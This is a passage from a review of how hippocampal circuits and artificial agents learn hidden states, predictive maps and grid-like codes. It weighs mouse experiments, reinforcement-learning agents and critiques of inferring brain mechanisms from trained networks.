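The mice first licked all along the corridor, then mainly around both reward zones. Next they learned to stop licking once they had drunk. This made them nearly perfect on near trials, but on far trials they still started licking at the near zone. Finally they learned to wait until the far zone before licking on far trials.

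CA1 activity also changed in stages. At first, cells that fired in one grey stretch often fired in the others too. By the third session, each grey stretch within a track had largely developed its own pattern of activity. Activity then began to differ between the two tracks, generally first in the stretch before the far zone and later in the stretch before the near zone. It stayed similar on both tracks at the start and end of the corridor. A learner that splits states only when it helps prediction would also not separate the tracks there, because after the reward a mouse knows nothing about the next trial until it sees the next cue.

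The order roughly matches what the mice had to know at each stage of licking. To ignore the far zone after drinking, a mouse has to treat that zone differently on the two tracks, and it can use the recent drink to tell them apart. To ignore the near zone, it has to remember the cue. But this match does not show that the new activity changed the licking. The mice's running speed changed over the same sessions, and both the activity and the behaviour could have resulted from learning elsewhere in the brain. The order is also an average across mice, and in some mice the activity already differed strongly between the two tracks at the beginning.

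During training, some cells that had responded to several grey stretches came to respond to only one, and others that had been active on both tracks became active on only one track. Sun and colleagues therefore prefer to call these cells "state cells" and argue that place cells and splitter cells are points on a continuum.

### New cues and longer corridors

Three of the trained mice then learned four new pairs of wall patterns, one after another. They needed an average of 147 trials to master a new pair, compared with 483 for the original. Outside the cue region, CA1 activity was much the same for the new and old cues, as if the mice had linked the new cues to states they had already learned.

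We would expect this kind of gain in sample efficiency from learning structure. However, the new cues always came after many sessions in the corridor, and no comparison group learned a new task with a different structure. With only three mice, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from reusing states and how much from practice at running, licking and noticing wall patterns.

Sun and colleagues also lengthened two of the grey stretches on occasional trials. On near trials, cells that normally fired just before the near zone kept firing throughout the longer stretch. On far trials, the activity moved on to the pattern that normally came before the far zone, then abruptly returned when the near zone appeared. A code for distance alone would have responded the same way on both tracks, so the activity must also have depended on which track the mouse was on.

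### Which models learn as the mice did

Sun and colleagues trained several models on sequences of symbols that stood for successive parts of the two tracks, then compared the models' internal activity with the recordings. Some were recurrent neural networks, which can retain the cue because their activity feeds back into the network. One common type is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Others were transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, which take a stretch of the past sequence as input.

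| Model | Separate activity for the two tracks by the end | Same order of separation as the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured causal graph | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent networks whose units compete (softmax) | Yes | No |
| Spiking network with competition and local, timing-based learning | Yes | No |
| Recurrent networks without competition | No | Not applicable |
| LSTM | Only with a penalty for similar activity | Not applicable |
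| Transformer | No | Not applicable |

The LSTMs and transformers predicted the next symbol accurately, even though their activity on the two tracks remained similar. A network can make different predictions from a small difference in its activity if its output connections pick up that difference. Solving the task therefore does not require separate patterns like those in CA1.

Models that did form separate patterns had either competition that let only a few units be active or a goal that rewarded separation. The clone model's success is unsurprising, since it represents different situations with different units by design. The spiking network is especially relevant to biology because its learning rule belongs to the same family as the spike-timing rules that could build an SR. This makes it hard to infer the brain's learning method from the finished code.

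The order of learning is more informative. The clone model consistently separated the stretch before the far zone first, as the mice did on average. The other models that ended with separate patterns often separated the stretch before the near zone first, or both at once. But the clone model's result depended on how Sun and colleagues encoded the reward. A mouse can see a reward zone and taste water at the same time, whereas the model accepts only one symbol at a time. The researchers gave it the symbol for the zone before the symbol for water, reasoning that mice see the zone ahead of them. When they reversed these symbols, the model often separated the near stretch first, though its final map was the same.

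The clone model is therefore the best of the models Sun and colleagues tested, but its advantage is fairly narrow. They did not test an SR or the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. They point out that an SR must be given its states in advance, and that the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine does not address how an animal could quickly learn new hidden states in a new environment.

*Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) had already applied the clone model to 11 earlier place-cell experiments, including the one with four connected boxes, in which locking the doors left place fields unchanged. In the model, a cell responds to a place because of the sequence of observations that leads there, and a locked door that looks like an open one changes few of those observations. The model's breadth is impressive, but Raju and colleagues already knew the experiments' results when they ran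 the simulations.

### Damaging the ventral hippocampus

Sun and colleagues' recordings cannot show whether the mice needed their hippocampus for the task. In *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, Bingman (2025) doubts that they did, because the task amounts to learning which of two patterns goes with which of two zones. Bingman also questions whether the same codes would form in animals navigating freely in natural surroundings.

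A task without a maze gives stronger evidence that the hippocampus matters. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues, 2024), mice chose between two levers, one of which produced sugar water on 70% of presses and the other on 10%. These probabilities swapped without warning after a mouse had chosen the better lever 10 to 32 times. Trained mice chose the better lever about 90% of the time just before a swap, and began to favour the other lever about four trials after it.

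A mouse could solve this task by Q-learning, or by inferring which of two hidden contexts it was in, "left is better" or "right is better". The context model fitted the choices better than Q-learning models did, including those that lowered the value of the unpressed lever after each reward.

The mice's inference was not ideal, however. An unrewarded press is three times as likely on the worse lever as on the better one, so it is useful evidence of a swap. But the best-fitting version of the context model used only rewards as evidence about the context. After an unrewarded press, its estimate of the context became slightly less certain, just as it would with the passing of any trial.

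Mishchanchuk and colleagues looked for signs of the same inference in dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that helps animals learn from reward. A reward for pressing the right lever should surprise a mouse more if pressing the left lever was rewarded on the previous trial, because the mouse then had reason to think the left lever was better. A basic Q-learning model predicts equal surprise in either case, since it keeps the two levers' values separate. In five mice, the dopamine response depended on the other lever's last result, as the context model predicted.

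Once the mice had learned the task, the researchers tested whether the hippocampus was necessary by using viruses to kill excitatory neurons in the lower (ventral) part of CA1 on both sides of the brain. Compared with three mice that had undergone sham surgery, the five mice with lesions chose the better lever less often. Their choices also fitted the context model less well, especially around swaps, and fitted Q-learning better.

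In a further experiment, the researchers damaged ventral CA1 on one side only and measured dopamine on that side. The dopamine signal lost nearly all signs of the inferred context in the five mice with lesions, but kept them in five controls. The lesions left the mice's choices largely intact, so a change in choices could not explain the loss.

These lesions are causal evidence that ventral CA1 contributes to inference about hidden states. However, the groups were small, and the experimenters knew which mice had lesions. The mice were also already experts, so the results concern the use of known contexts and don't show whether the hippocampus is needed to discover them. Killing the cells stops all of their activity, so the lesions alone cannot show which signal mattered.

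Mishchanchuk and colleagues recorded 592 ventral CA1 neurons in three intact mice. About 40% distinguished left from right presses, 20% distinguished the better lever from the worse one, and 30% distinguished the two contexts, whichever lever the mouse pressed.

A context signal could in principle be a by-product of the other two signals, so the researchers trained a decoder on only half of the kinds of trial. For example, they trained it to tell the contexts apart using only presses of the better lever, then tested it on presses of the worse lever. A decoder that had only learned to detect right presses would get the test trials wrong, but theirs identified the context well above chance. The population therefore carried a signal for the context itself. This part of the evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the context signal while leaving the rest of the activity alone.

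### Hidden states and predictive maps together

Inferring the current hidden state and predicting what will follow are separate tasks, and a brain could do both by storing an SR over the hidden states it infers. Such an SR would produce splitter cells for the stem of the figure-of-eight maze. Madarasz's learner already does both, inferring a context and keeping a predictive map for each one. Splitter cells and Sun and colleagues' state cells are therefore evidence against an SR over visible places, but not against predictive maps in general.

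The two theories give competing explanations of why a particular cell fires. In the clone model, a cell's activity depends on the probability that the animal is in a certain state now, whereas in an SR it depends on how soon and how often the animal will be in that state. The clone model handles the locked doors more easily, while the SR more directly explains why place fields skew backwards when a rat always runs the same way.

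An SR over hidden states and a clone model also predict different mistakes when a route changes. The SR would still adapt poorly, as an ordinary SR does, because splitting the states does not update the rows for distant states, whereas a clone model could use the change in its next plan. Experimenters could look for the SR's mistake by changing a distant part of the route, without allowing replay, in mice whose CA1 already distinguishes two tracks.

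CA1 seems to predict much less far ahead than the subiculum, so it might mostly represent the current hidden state while the subiculum adds longer-range predictions. Testing this would require recording from both regions while an animal learns a task with hidden states.

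## What artificial agents gain from learning structure

A researcher can remove one component of an artificial agent, retrain the rest on the same experience, and measure how much the component contributed. This makes agents a good test of whether learning structure improves efficiency, even if they work nothing like a brain. The test needs careful controls, because an agent that learns structure often also gets a larger network, more training or more time to compute.

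### Prediction as a side task

An agent can benefit from learning to predict even if it never plans. In *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) trained agents to find a hidden reward in a grid of 64 squares. Each agent had an encoder, a network that turned a picture of the grid into a short list of numbers, and a second network, trained by Q-learning, that used the list to estimate the value of each move. Some agents also had a third network that learned to predict the encoder's next list. Its errors helped train the encoder, but the agents did not use its predictions to choose moves.

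An encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every square the same list, so Fang and Stachenfeld also trained it to give randomly chosen squares different lists. They compared three agents: one that learned only values, one that also learned to separate squares, and a third that learned to predict as well. All three had the same encoder, value network and amount of training.

With ten numbers in the list, all three agents learned the task, but the predictive agent reached the top score in the fewest training steps. It could also learn with shorter lists, while the other two did worse. Fang and Stachenfeld show these gains as learning curves and give no overall percentage. Prediction improved sample efficiency mostly in small networks, and it added no calculation when the agent chose an action.

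They then moved the reward, froze the encoder and retrained only the value network. Agents that had learned to predict further ahead, with discount factors up to 0.8 (a horizon of about five steps), learned the new goal faster than agents that predicted only the next step. The advantage was larger with longer lists. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, since Fang and Stachenfeld tried four combinations of training weights for one-step prediction and eight for each longer horizon.

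The benefit of prediction disappeared as the results of moves became more random. When the researchers kept the reward in place but scrambled the connections between squares, the predictive agents learned the new task more slowly than the agent that only separated squares. Their encoders had organised the squares around connections that no longer existed.

### One set of predictions for many goals

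Successor features let an agent reuse a few old policies when its goal changes. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) reported that this gave good policies on unseen tasks almost immediately. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to produce good policies just as quickly for any goal. The agent first learns from a record of moves without rewards. Once researchers specify the rewards, it has to act well without planning or further training.

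In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) tested this on 13 benchmark tasks. They compared zero-shot agents with a standard agent trained separately on each task, using the same recorded moves but with the rewards included. When the recordings were good, their best zero-shot agent reached 85% of the standard agent's performance.

The zero-shot agent used a forward-backward representation, which compresses the successor representation into two sets of numbers. F describes where an action tends to lead under a given policy, and B describes each state as a destination. Multiplying the two gives the expected discounted visits to state s′, relative to how common s′ is in the data:

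M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

For one policy in a maze with 1,000 places, storing 50 numbers per place in each of the two sets would take 100,000 numbers, compared with a million for the full matrix. To pursue a new goal, the agent averages B over a sample of states, weighting each state by its reward. The result, z, identifies both the goal and the policy for it. The agent then takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simpler versions may need a computationally intensive search for the best policy when given a new goal.

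Unlike the other agent, the zero-shot agent did not need new training for each task, and it needed rewards for only a sample of states. It also chose its actions without the heavy planning that a model-based agent needs when its goal changes. It still used as much experience of the environment as the other agent, because both learned from the same moves.

Compression limits which goals the agent can pursue well. Touati and colleagues also tested successor features with ten ways of learning the basic features, and most gave inconsistent results. The main exception used smooth patterns closely related to the eigenvectors of M. Newer agents can learn the features and predictions together. The one in *TD-JEPA* (2025) does this by predicting its own internal descriptions of future states. But its guarantee of optimal behaviour, like the one in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task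 Sampling* (2026), covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features.

### Chaining policies together

An agent may have no stored policy that can reach a distant goal. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) built an agent that predicts where a sequence of policies would take it. Their "jumpy" model samples states the agent might reach many steps later under a given policy.

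The method relies on reading the discount factor as a chance of survival. With γ = 0.99, a run has a 1% chance of ending at each step. Suppose that, if the run continues, the agent has a 2% chance of switching from its first policy to its second. At each step, the run then ends with probability 0.01 and the agent switches with probability 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. The chance that the run ends before the switch is 0.01/0.0298, or about 34%. The planner samples a state from the first policy's predictions, then samples another from where the second policy would lead from there. It estimates the plan's value as

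100 × (0.34 × reward in the first state + 0.66 × reward in the second)

The factor of 100 is the average length of a run. Averaging over many pairs of samples gives the right value if the model is accurate.

Farebrother and colleagues tested the planner on simulated tasks in which a four-legged "ant" crossed mazes or a robot arm moved cubes. They trained several kinds of policy, including one that simply imitates recorded behaviour and a hierarchical version that also sets subgoals. The table gives some of the success rates.

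| Task | Type of policy | Policy alone | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Hierarchical imitation | 94% | 94% |
| Giant maze | Hierarchical imitation | 42% | 79% |
| Giant maze | Simple imitation | 0% | 3% |
| Three cubes | Simple imitation | 9% | 92% |
| Four cubes | Hierarchical imitation | 24% | 67% |

On the longer tasks, planning with the jumpy model improved success by 201% on average over planning with a one-step model. The comparison was well controlled because both models had the same architecture and training procedure, apart from the inputs that specified the policy and horizon. Planning with the jumpy model also did 89% better than generalised policy improvement, which used the same model but did not chain policies.

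Predicting in long jumps reduces the number of predictions each plan needs, since two jumps of 50 to 100 steps reach as far ahead as 100 to 200 one-step predictions. But the planner still did far more calculation than an agent that followed one policy, because it evaluated 256 sequences in the mazes and 1,024 in the cube tasks. Each type of policy also needed its own model, trained for three million steps.

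More accurate predictions did not always lead to much better choices. An extra training objective reduced errors in long-range predictions by as much as 28%, but improved planning success by only about 5% on average. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the small improvement in planning to the planner's shorter horizon, since most of the extra accuracy was in predictions more than 200 steps ahead.

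### When the environment changes

Stored predictions are reliable only if actions still lead where they used to. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained forward-backward agents on rooms whose doors were in different places. An agent learned to go to the correct door when it was trained on one layout at a time, but when it was trained on a mixture, it averaged the predictions from different layouts and learned a policy that suited none of them. A successor representation has the same problem with hidden states.

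Bobrin and colleagues fixed this by adding a network that infers the layout from a short record of movement. Their agents earned up to twice as much reward as the comparison agents, including in environments they had not trained on. The researchers trained the room agents on 30 layouts and tested them on 20 new ones. Adapting still required some experience of the new environment, though the record of movement contained no rewards.

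A similar approach helps when goals change but the environment does not. In Madarasz's 2019 maze, the start and goal moved every 20 runs. An agent that inferred which of its four predictive maps to use reached the goals in fewer steps than one that used generalised policy improvement with the same number of maps. It also outperformed an agent that Madarasz had set to use a separate map for each quarter of the maze. Madarasz tuned the learning and exploration rates for every agent, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the difference.

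### Learning structure from a series of tasks

An agent can also learn structure without being trained to predict. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train a recurrent network on many related tasks and include its most recent reward among its inputs. They then freeze its connection weights, so it can learn a new task only through changes in its activity.

In experiments published in 2016 and 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained such networks with an ordinary model-free algorithm. They trained some of them on pairs of coupled slot machines like those of Acuña and Schrater. On new coupled pairs, these networks did better than standard methods, including the Gittins index, that treat the machines as independent.

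Another task had eleven machines. One of the first ten paid much more than the others. The eleventh paid very little, but the size of its payment revealed which machine was best. Finding the best machine by trying the ten in random order takes 5.5 pulls on average, whereas one pull of the eleventh identifies it. The network learned to start with the eleventh machine, although a method that considered each machine separately would have no reason to choose one that paid so little.

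In the 2018 paper, a network learned a version of Harlow's monkey task and could then solve new problems after a single trial. The networks learned each new task from little experience, but only after practising on thousands of similar tasks. Standard methods had no such practice, so the comparison with them favours the networks. In 2023 a DeepMind team scaled up the approach and reported an agent that adapted to unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world about as quickly as people did, again after vast amounts of practice.

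### Agents that learn a world model

World-model agents learn to predict what will happen next, and may discover hidden features of the environment because doing so improves their predictions. Zhu describes how an agent can use such a model to plan at the moment of choice or to train a policy on simulated experience.

In 2021 an agent called EfficientZero used a learned model to plan its moves in Atari video games. After two hours of play per game, it scored about as well as DQN, an earlier model-free agent, did with 500 times as much experience. The agents differed in many other ways, so the learned model does not explain all of the improvement. In 2023 a model-free agent called BBF also reached human-level scores after two hours of play. BBF learned to predict its own future internal states as a side task, but it did not plan. Planning therefore seems unnecessary for much of the gain in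 sample efficiency.

DreamerV3, also released in 2023, offers a better-controlled comparison. It trains its policy on imagined experience. Its developers removed different training signals from the network that represents the agent's situation. Performance fell much more without the signal from predicting observations than without the signals from predicting rewards and values, so the agent had evidently learned most of its useful representation without relying on reward.

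DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Its successor, Dreamer 4, collected them in 2025 after learning only from recorded play, without practising in the game. It outperformed an earlier agent trained on about 100 times as much recorded play, but found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

### Good performance with a poor map

Some systems perform well without learning much of the structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between a given start and destination 97% of the time.

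The network's performance collapsed when the researchers forced detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn with the lowest predicted probability, only 66% of the network's routes remained valid. At a 10% chance, only 6% did. A network trained on random walks was much more robust, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes included impossible streets and flyovers.

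The researchers also tested whether a network allowed the same onward routes when two taxi journeys with the same destination reached the same intersection in different ways. It should, because how the taxi got there no longer matters. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

The more recent *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) shows that the reconstructed map was partly misleading. The researchers could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the random-walk network's internal activity. When they changed the activity that represented the taxi's position, the network usually chose the right move for the new position. The network had a faithful map, but it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position during unusually long or indirect journeys. Strengthening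 the signal for the correct position raised the network's success rate after detours from 63% to 72%.

The original criticism still holds for the network trained on shortest routes, where only 12.7% of intersections passed the same test. The networks differed in size and amount of training data, which could explain some of the gap. But a network trained on slightly varied shortest routes was as large as the random-walk network and had about a third as much data, and only 17.1% of its intersections passed. Networks seem to learn less about the city from efficient routes than from random walks.

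Beckmann and colleagues also compared two smaller networks of equal size, both trained on random walks. One was trained to predict its own next internal state as well. This raised the share of street connections they could recover from 82% to 95%, but success after detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

Predicting well does not guarantee that a network has learned structure it can reuse. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, whereas a comparison model given the planets' masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

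In the board game Othello, networks tended to group together different positions that allowed the same next moves. This is enough to play legally but can cause mistakes on other tasks. Networks that distinguished the boards better also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces. Learning the structure thus helped most when the task changed. The theorem that general agents contain world models is consistent with these results because it applies only to agents competent at a wide range of goals.

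### Which tasks repay the effort

These comparisons support the efficiency claim most strongly for environments where goals change often but the results of actions stay the same and are fairly predictable. In such environments, an agent can learn the structure once and use it for many goals. Jumpy predictions help most when goals are far away. For a single familiar goal, as with the shortest taxi routes, an agent can do very well with much less structure.

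The number of goals needed to justify learning the structure depends on how much training it takes. Suppose training a zero-shot agent takes as much computation as training five specialists. For three goals, the specialists need less computation and usually perform better. For 50 goals, the zero-shot agent needs a tenth of the training, and a score of 85% may be good enough. If the environment changes after the third goal, the agent may have to relearn its predictions before they have saved any computation overall.

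## What an artificial agent can show about a brain

Researchers also train networks to find out how brains work. They train a network on a task and then find units in it whose activity resembles that of real neurons. From this they infer that the brain does the same task in the same way.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) point out in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that many different tasks can lead to the same units, so a resemblance between an artificial agent's units and the brain's cannot show which task the brain is solving. Most tasks also have many solutions, so a network trained on the task the brain solves may still end up with units unlike the brain's.

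One trained network that does a task is enough to show that its mechanism could work. To conclude that the task's demands favour that mechanism, researchers need many networks, trained on this task and on others, because the claim is that most systems that learn the task would develop the same mechanism. To conclude that the brain uses it, they need experiments on the brain. Papers about grid cells have often treated evidence for one of these conclusions as evidence for another.

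### Networks that developed grids

The task in these papers is path integration, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units on it. At each step the network received the speed and direction of a simulated animal and learned to output the animal's coordinates. After training, some units were active at several evenly spaced places, while others were active along a wall or in parallel bands. The wall units appeared early in training and the grid-like ones later. In rats, cells that respond to walls are present about two weeks after birth, and grid cells mature at about four weeks.

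In a square arena, the network's grids were rectangular, whereas real ones are usually hexagonal. The grids also appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise, penalised high activity and often set the animal's speed to zero, so that the network had to hold a position in memory. Brains are noisy and must limit their energy use, so these additions are reasonable, but they mean that path integration alone did not produce the grids.

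In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) re-examined its units and found that they scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than maps of smoothed random noise. When the researchers removed a wall and the simulated animal walked beyond where the wall had stood, the units' activity usually froze.

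Sorscher and colleagues got much better grids from a simpler network. They trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates, and gave each cell a central bump of activity with a ring of inhibition around it. They also prevented the network's units from having negative activity. Many units then developed regular hexagonal grids. Keeping the connections weak helped the network track position outside the arena where it had trained.

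### Where the hexagons came from

Sorscher and colleagues explain the hexagons by the shape of the place-cell targets. The network reproduces the targets efficiently by relying on the wave patterns that are strongest in them. In a plain bump, the broadest waves are strongest. Subtracting a wider bump of equal volume cancels the broadest waves, so waves of some intermediate length become the strongest.

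For example, suppose the central bump has width σ and the surround has width 2σ. The strength of a wave of frequency k (in radians per unit of distance) is then proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−4σ²k²/2)

This is zero when k = 0 and largest when k is about 0.96/σ, which corresponds to a wavelength of 6.5σ. With σ = 12 cm, the strongest waves are 78 cm long. Three of them at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal grid with fields about 91 cm apart. According to the theory, this combination dominates when activity cannot be negative.

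Doubling σ would double the spacing, so the choice of targets determines the grid. The calculation also involves no movement. Sorscher and colleagues obtained the same hexagons from a feedforward network that does no path integration, and they accept that grid cells alone do not imply path integration.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, mostly using settings close to those that had produced grids before. They were lenient, counting a network as possibly grid-like if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grids, and none did when the training targets were coordinates or plain bumps.

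Even an inhibitory surround was usually not enough. The researchers varied the balance between centre and surround within the range where the theory allows grids. Only one of 1,086 runs did better than the target Sorscher and colleagues had used in their code, and two repeats of that run with different random starting points failed.

Unlike these targets, real place cells show no inhibitory surround, their fields vary in size, and many have more than one field. When Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete gave the targets several fields of mixed sizes, the networks still tracked position well but no longer developed grids. The networks that did develop grids had only one spacing each, whereas an animal's grid cells come in several groups, or modules, each with its own spacing.

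In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) respond to a reply from Sorscher and colleagues. By their account, Sorscher and colleagues argued that the existing theory already covered the negative results and that the grids were robust to changes in the targets' width, and supplied new code in which plain bumps produced square grids. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues object that the reply tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm, while the grids proved fragile between 8 and 20 cm. They add that the new code depended on a high rate of dropout, a method that randomly silences units during training. With less dropout the grids vanished, though the network could still path-integrate.

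Both sides accept that the shape of the targets matters a great deal. They dispute whether the grids can fairly be described as a result of path integration. On this evidence, a network with grid-like units can path-integrate, but path integration alone does not favour such units. Sensitivity to settings is a weaker objection than it sounds, because evolution could have found the right settings. A more serious objection is that real place cells lack the surround.

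### A better account of what grids are good for

In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review about a decade of such theories. They conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code for position that also makes path integration possible, though not the most efficient code for position alone.

For example, suppose an animal in a corridor has 12 cells to represent its place. If each cell stands for one place, the code covers 12 places and is easy to update, because a step to the right activates the next cell. If every combination of active and silent cells stands for a different place, the code covers 4,096 places, but the animal has to learn separately what each combination should become after a step.

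A grid code divides the cells into groups, for example one of five cells whose pattern repeats every five places and one of seven cells whose pattern repeats every seven. The pair of active cells is then different in each of 35 places. A step to the right moves the activity one cell along in both groups, wherever the animal is. This only works because the cells in a group have the same pattern, shifted by different amounts.

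That regularity is an inefficient way to represent position alone. Every cell in the group of five responds the same way at place 1 as at place 6, so none of them can help tell those places apart. Dorrell and Whittington report that theories without path integration produce place cells, irregular fields, or hexagonal grids rotated relative to one another, but not the aligned, shifted copies found in real modules.

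They also searched for the best code under different requirements with few neurons available, using two measures of quality. The linear measure keeps increasing as a code further separates places that are already easy to distinguish, while the nonlinear one does not.

| Measure of quality | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
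| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

When neurons were plentiful, place cells were best in every case. This is much better evidence about what the task demands than a single trained network, because the grids appear and disappear with the requirement. However, theorists knew what real modules look like when they chose their measures. The code also still lacks some features of the real system, such as cells that combine a grid with a preferred heading.

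The evidence that brains use grid cells for path integration comes mostly from animals. Dorrell and Whittington cite a 2018 experiment in which a genetic change disrupted grid cells in mice, left other spatial cells intact and impaired path integration. They consider such evidence specific and strong. Sorscher and colleagues cite the same experiment but stress that grid cells are hard to disturb cleanly, and they treat the link as an open question.

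Trained networks may not path-integrate the way brains seem to. According to Dorrell and Whittington, units with band-like fields track position in several standard recurrent networks, and the networks can do this without their grid units. One analysis found that such networks split movement in two dimensions into two one-dimensional problems. Sorscher and colleagues, however, found that removing the most grid-like units from their network badly damaged its tracking. Whatever explains the disagreement, a network can have units that resemble the brain's without using the same mechanism.

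### Spatial cells in networks that do not navigate

If networks trained on other tasks develop the same units, finding those units in a navigating network is weak evidence about navigation. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like patterns in a network that had no memory and estimated its location from single images. In a separate path-integrating network, the patterns were hexagonal or four-sided depending on technical settings such as the learning rate. They took this as support for grids as a universal code. But their networks learned to reproduce simulated place cells, modelled as the same kind of plain bumps as in Banino's network, so the targets may again have been responsible for the patterns.

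Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, showed views of a virtual room to networks built to recognise objects. Many units behaved like place cells, border cells or head-direction cells. So did units in untrained networks with random connections. When the researchers excluded the units that resembled spatial cells, a decoder could still work out position from the rest.

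This undermines the inference that a network with place-like units must have learned to navigate. It is weaker evidence that real place cells are dispensable, because an outside decoder can use information that an animal's brain might ignore, and these networks did not navigate, so their navigation could not be impaired. The place, border and head-direction units also do not settle the argument about hexagonal grids.

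The activity of a whole population does not identify a single task either. Because a grid module repeats in two directions, its possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In *The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), under some general assumptions, a need to add up movements and a need to preserve distances each lead to a torus. But a torus does not guarantee a hexagonal pattern. In the paper's simulations, hexagonal patterns appeared reliably only when the torus was of intermediate size, and outside that range the patterns were diffuse or square.

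### When a good fit means little

Researchers often test how well a network's activity predicts recordings from a brain, rather than comparing units by eye. Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that some path-integrating networks could predict activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice could. This seems like strong evidence that the networks work as the cortex does.

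Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suspected that the scores reflected how varied a network's activity was. They measured this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one independent direction of activity. If activity varies equally along ten directions, the ratio is 10. If 90% of the variance lies along one of them and the others share the rest, it is about 1.2. Across combinations of network type and activation function, a higher ratio went with better predictions. A regression can build a match more easily from a varied set of units, so a network can score well without sharing the brain's mechanism.

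Sorscher and colleagues ran a control on 778 entorhinal neurons from rats. They generated random patterns with the same average activity and correlations as the real cells, but no other structure. These patterns predicted the recordings about as well as another animal's neurons did. The trained network did nearly as well, and so did Banino's, despite its poor grids. Although the test could reject a set of perfectly regular grids, it could not distinguish a path integrator from noise with the same average activity and correlations as the real cells.

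### Hippocampal likenesses in a predicting agent

Fang and Stachenfeld measured how fast their agents learned and also compared them with brains. They treated the prediction network as a model of the hippocampus, the encoder as the visual cortex, and the value network as the striatum, a region that helps animals learn from reward. In a square arena, units in the prediction network developed compact fields like those of place cells. On a circular track, the fields shifted backwards and gathered near the reward, more than they did after the researchers shuffled the network's connections.

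They also simulated a maze in which the agent alternates between left and right turns after a shared stem. Because this requires memory, they gave the agents a fading trace of recent observations. Near the start of the stem, the trace made activity differ between left-turn and right-turn runs, whether or not an agent had learned to predict. The difference grew again near the turn only in the predicting agent. Real splitter cells show a similar pattern, with the smallest difference in the middle of the stem.

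However, the comparison doesn't show whether the likenesses come from prediction or from training the network that stood for the hippocampus on almost anything about the maze. In the agent that did not learn to predict, nothing trained that network, so it kept its random starting connections. The crowding near the reward is especially ambiguous, since Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki's model produced it in a layer that made no predictions.

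Fang and Stachenfeld conclude only that the hippocampus might help other regions learn useful representations, even if an animal never uses hippocampal predictions to plan. Their agents show that this could work. Experiments could distinguish this idea from the usual predictive-map claim.

### What such models are for

In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) argue that researchers can use trained networks to ask why a brain works as it does. Researchers can find out when networks optimised for a task come to share the characteristics of people who do it. Kanwisher and colleagues argue that this approach has worked well for vision and hearing.

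Face recognition is a good example. People have unusual trouble recognising upside-down faces. In a 2023 study by Katharina Dobs and others, networks trained to identify faces had the same trouble, but networks trained to recognise objects did not. A network trained to tell cars apart did worse with upside-down cars. The face network alone could not have shown why the effect occurs, but the comparison suggests that it comes from learning fine distinctions among things that are usually upright, and that it need not involve anything peculiar to faces.

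Also in 2023, Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin used formal logic to set out arguments that draw conclusions about brains from artificial networks. In a common version, the premises are that a network that works as the brain does will match the brain's activity or behaviour, and that a particular network does match. The conclusion is that this network must work as the brain does. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet. Their criticism also applies to other kinds of model.

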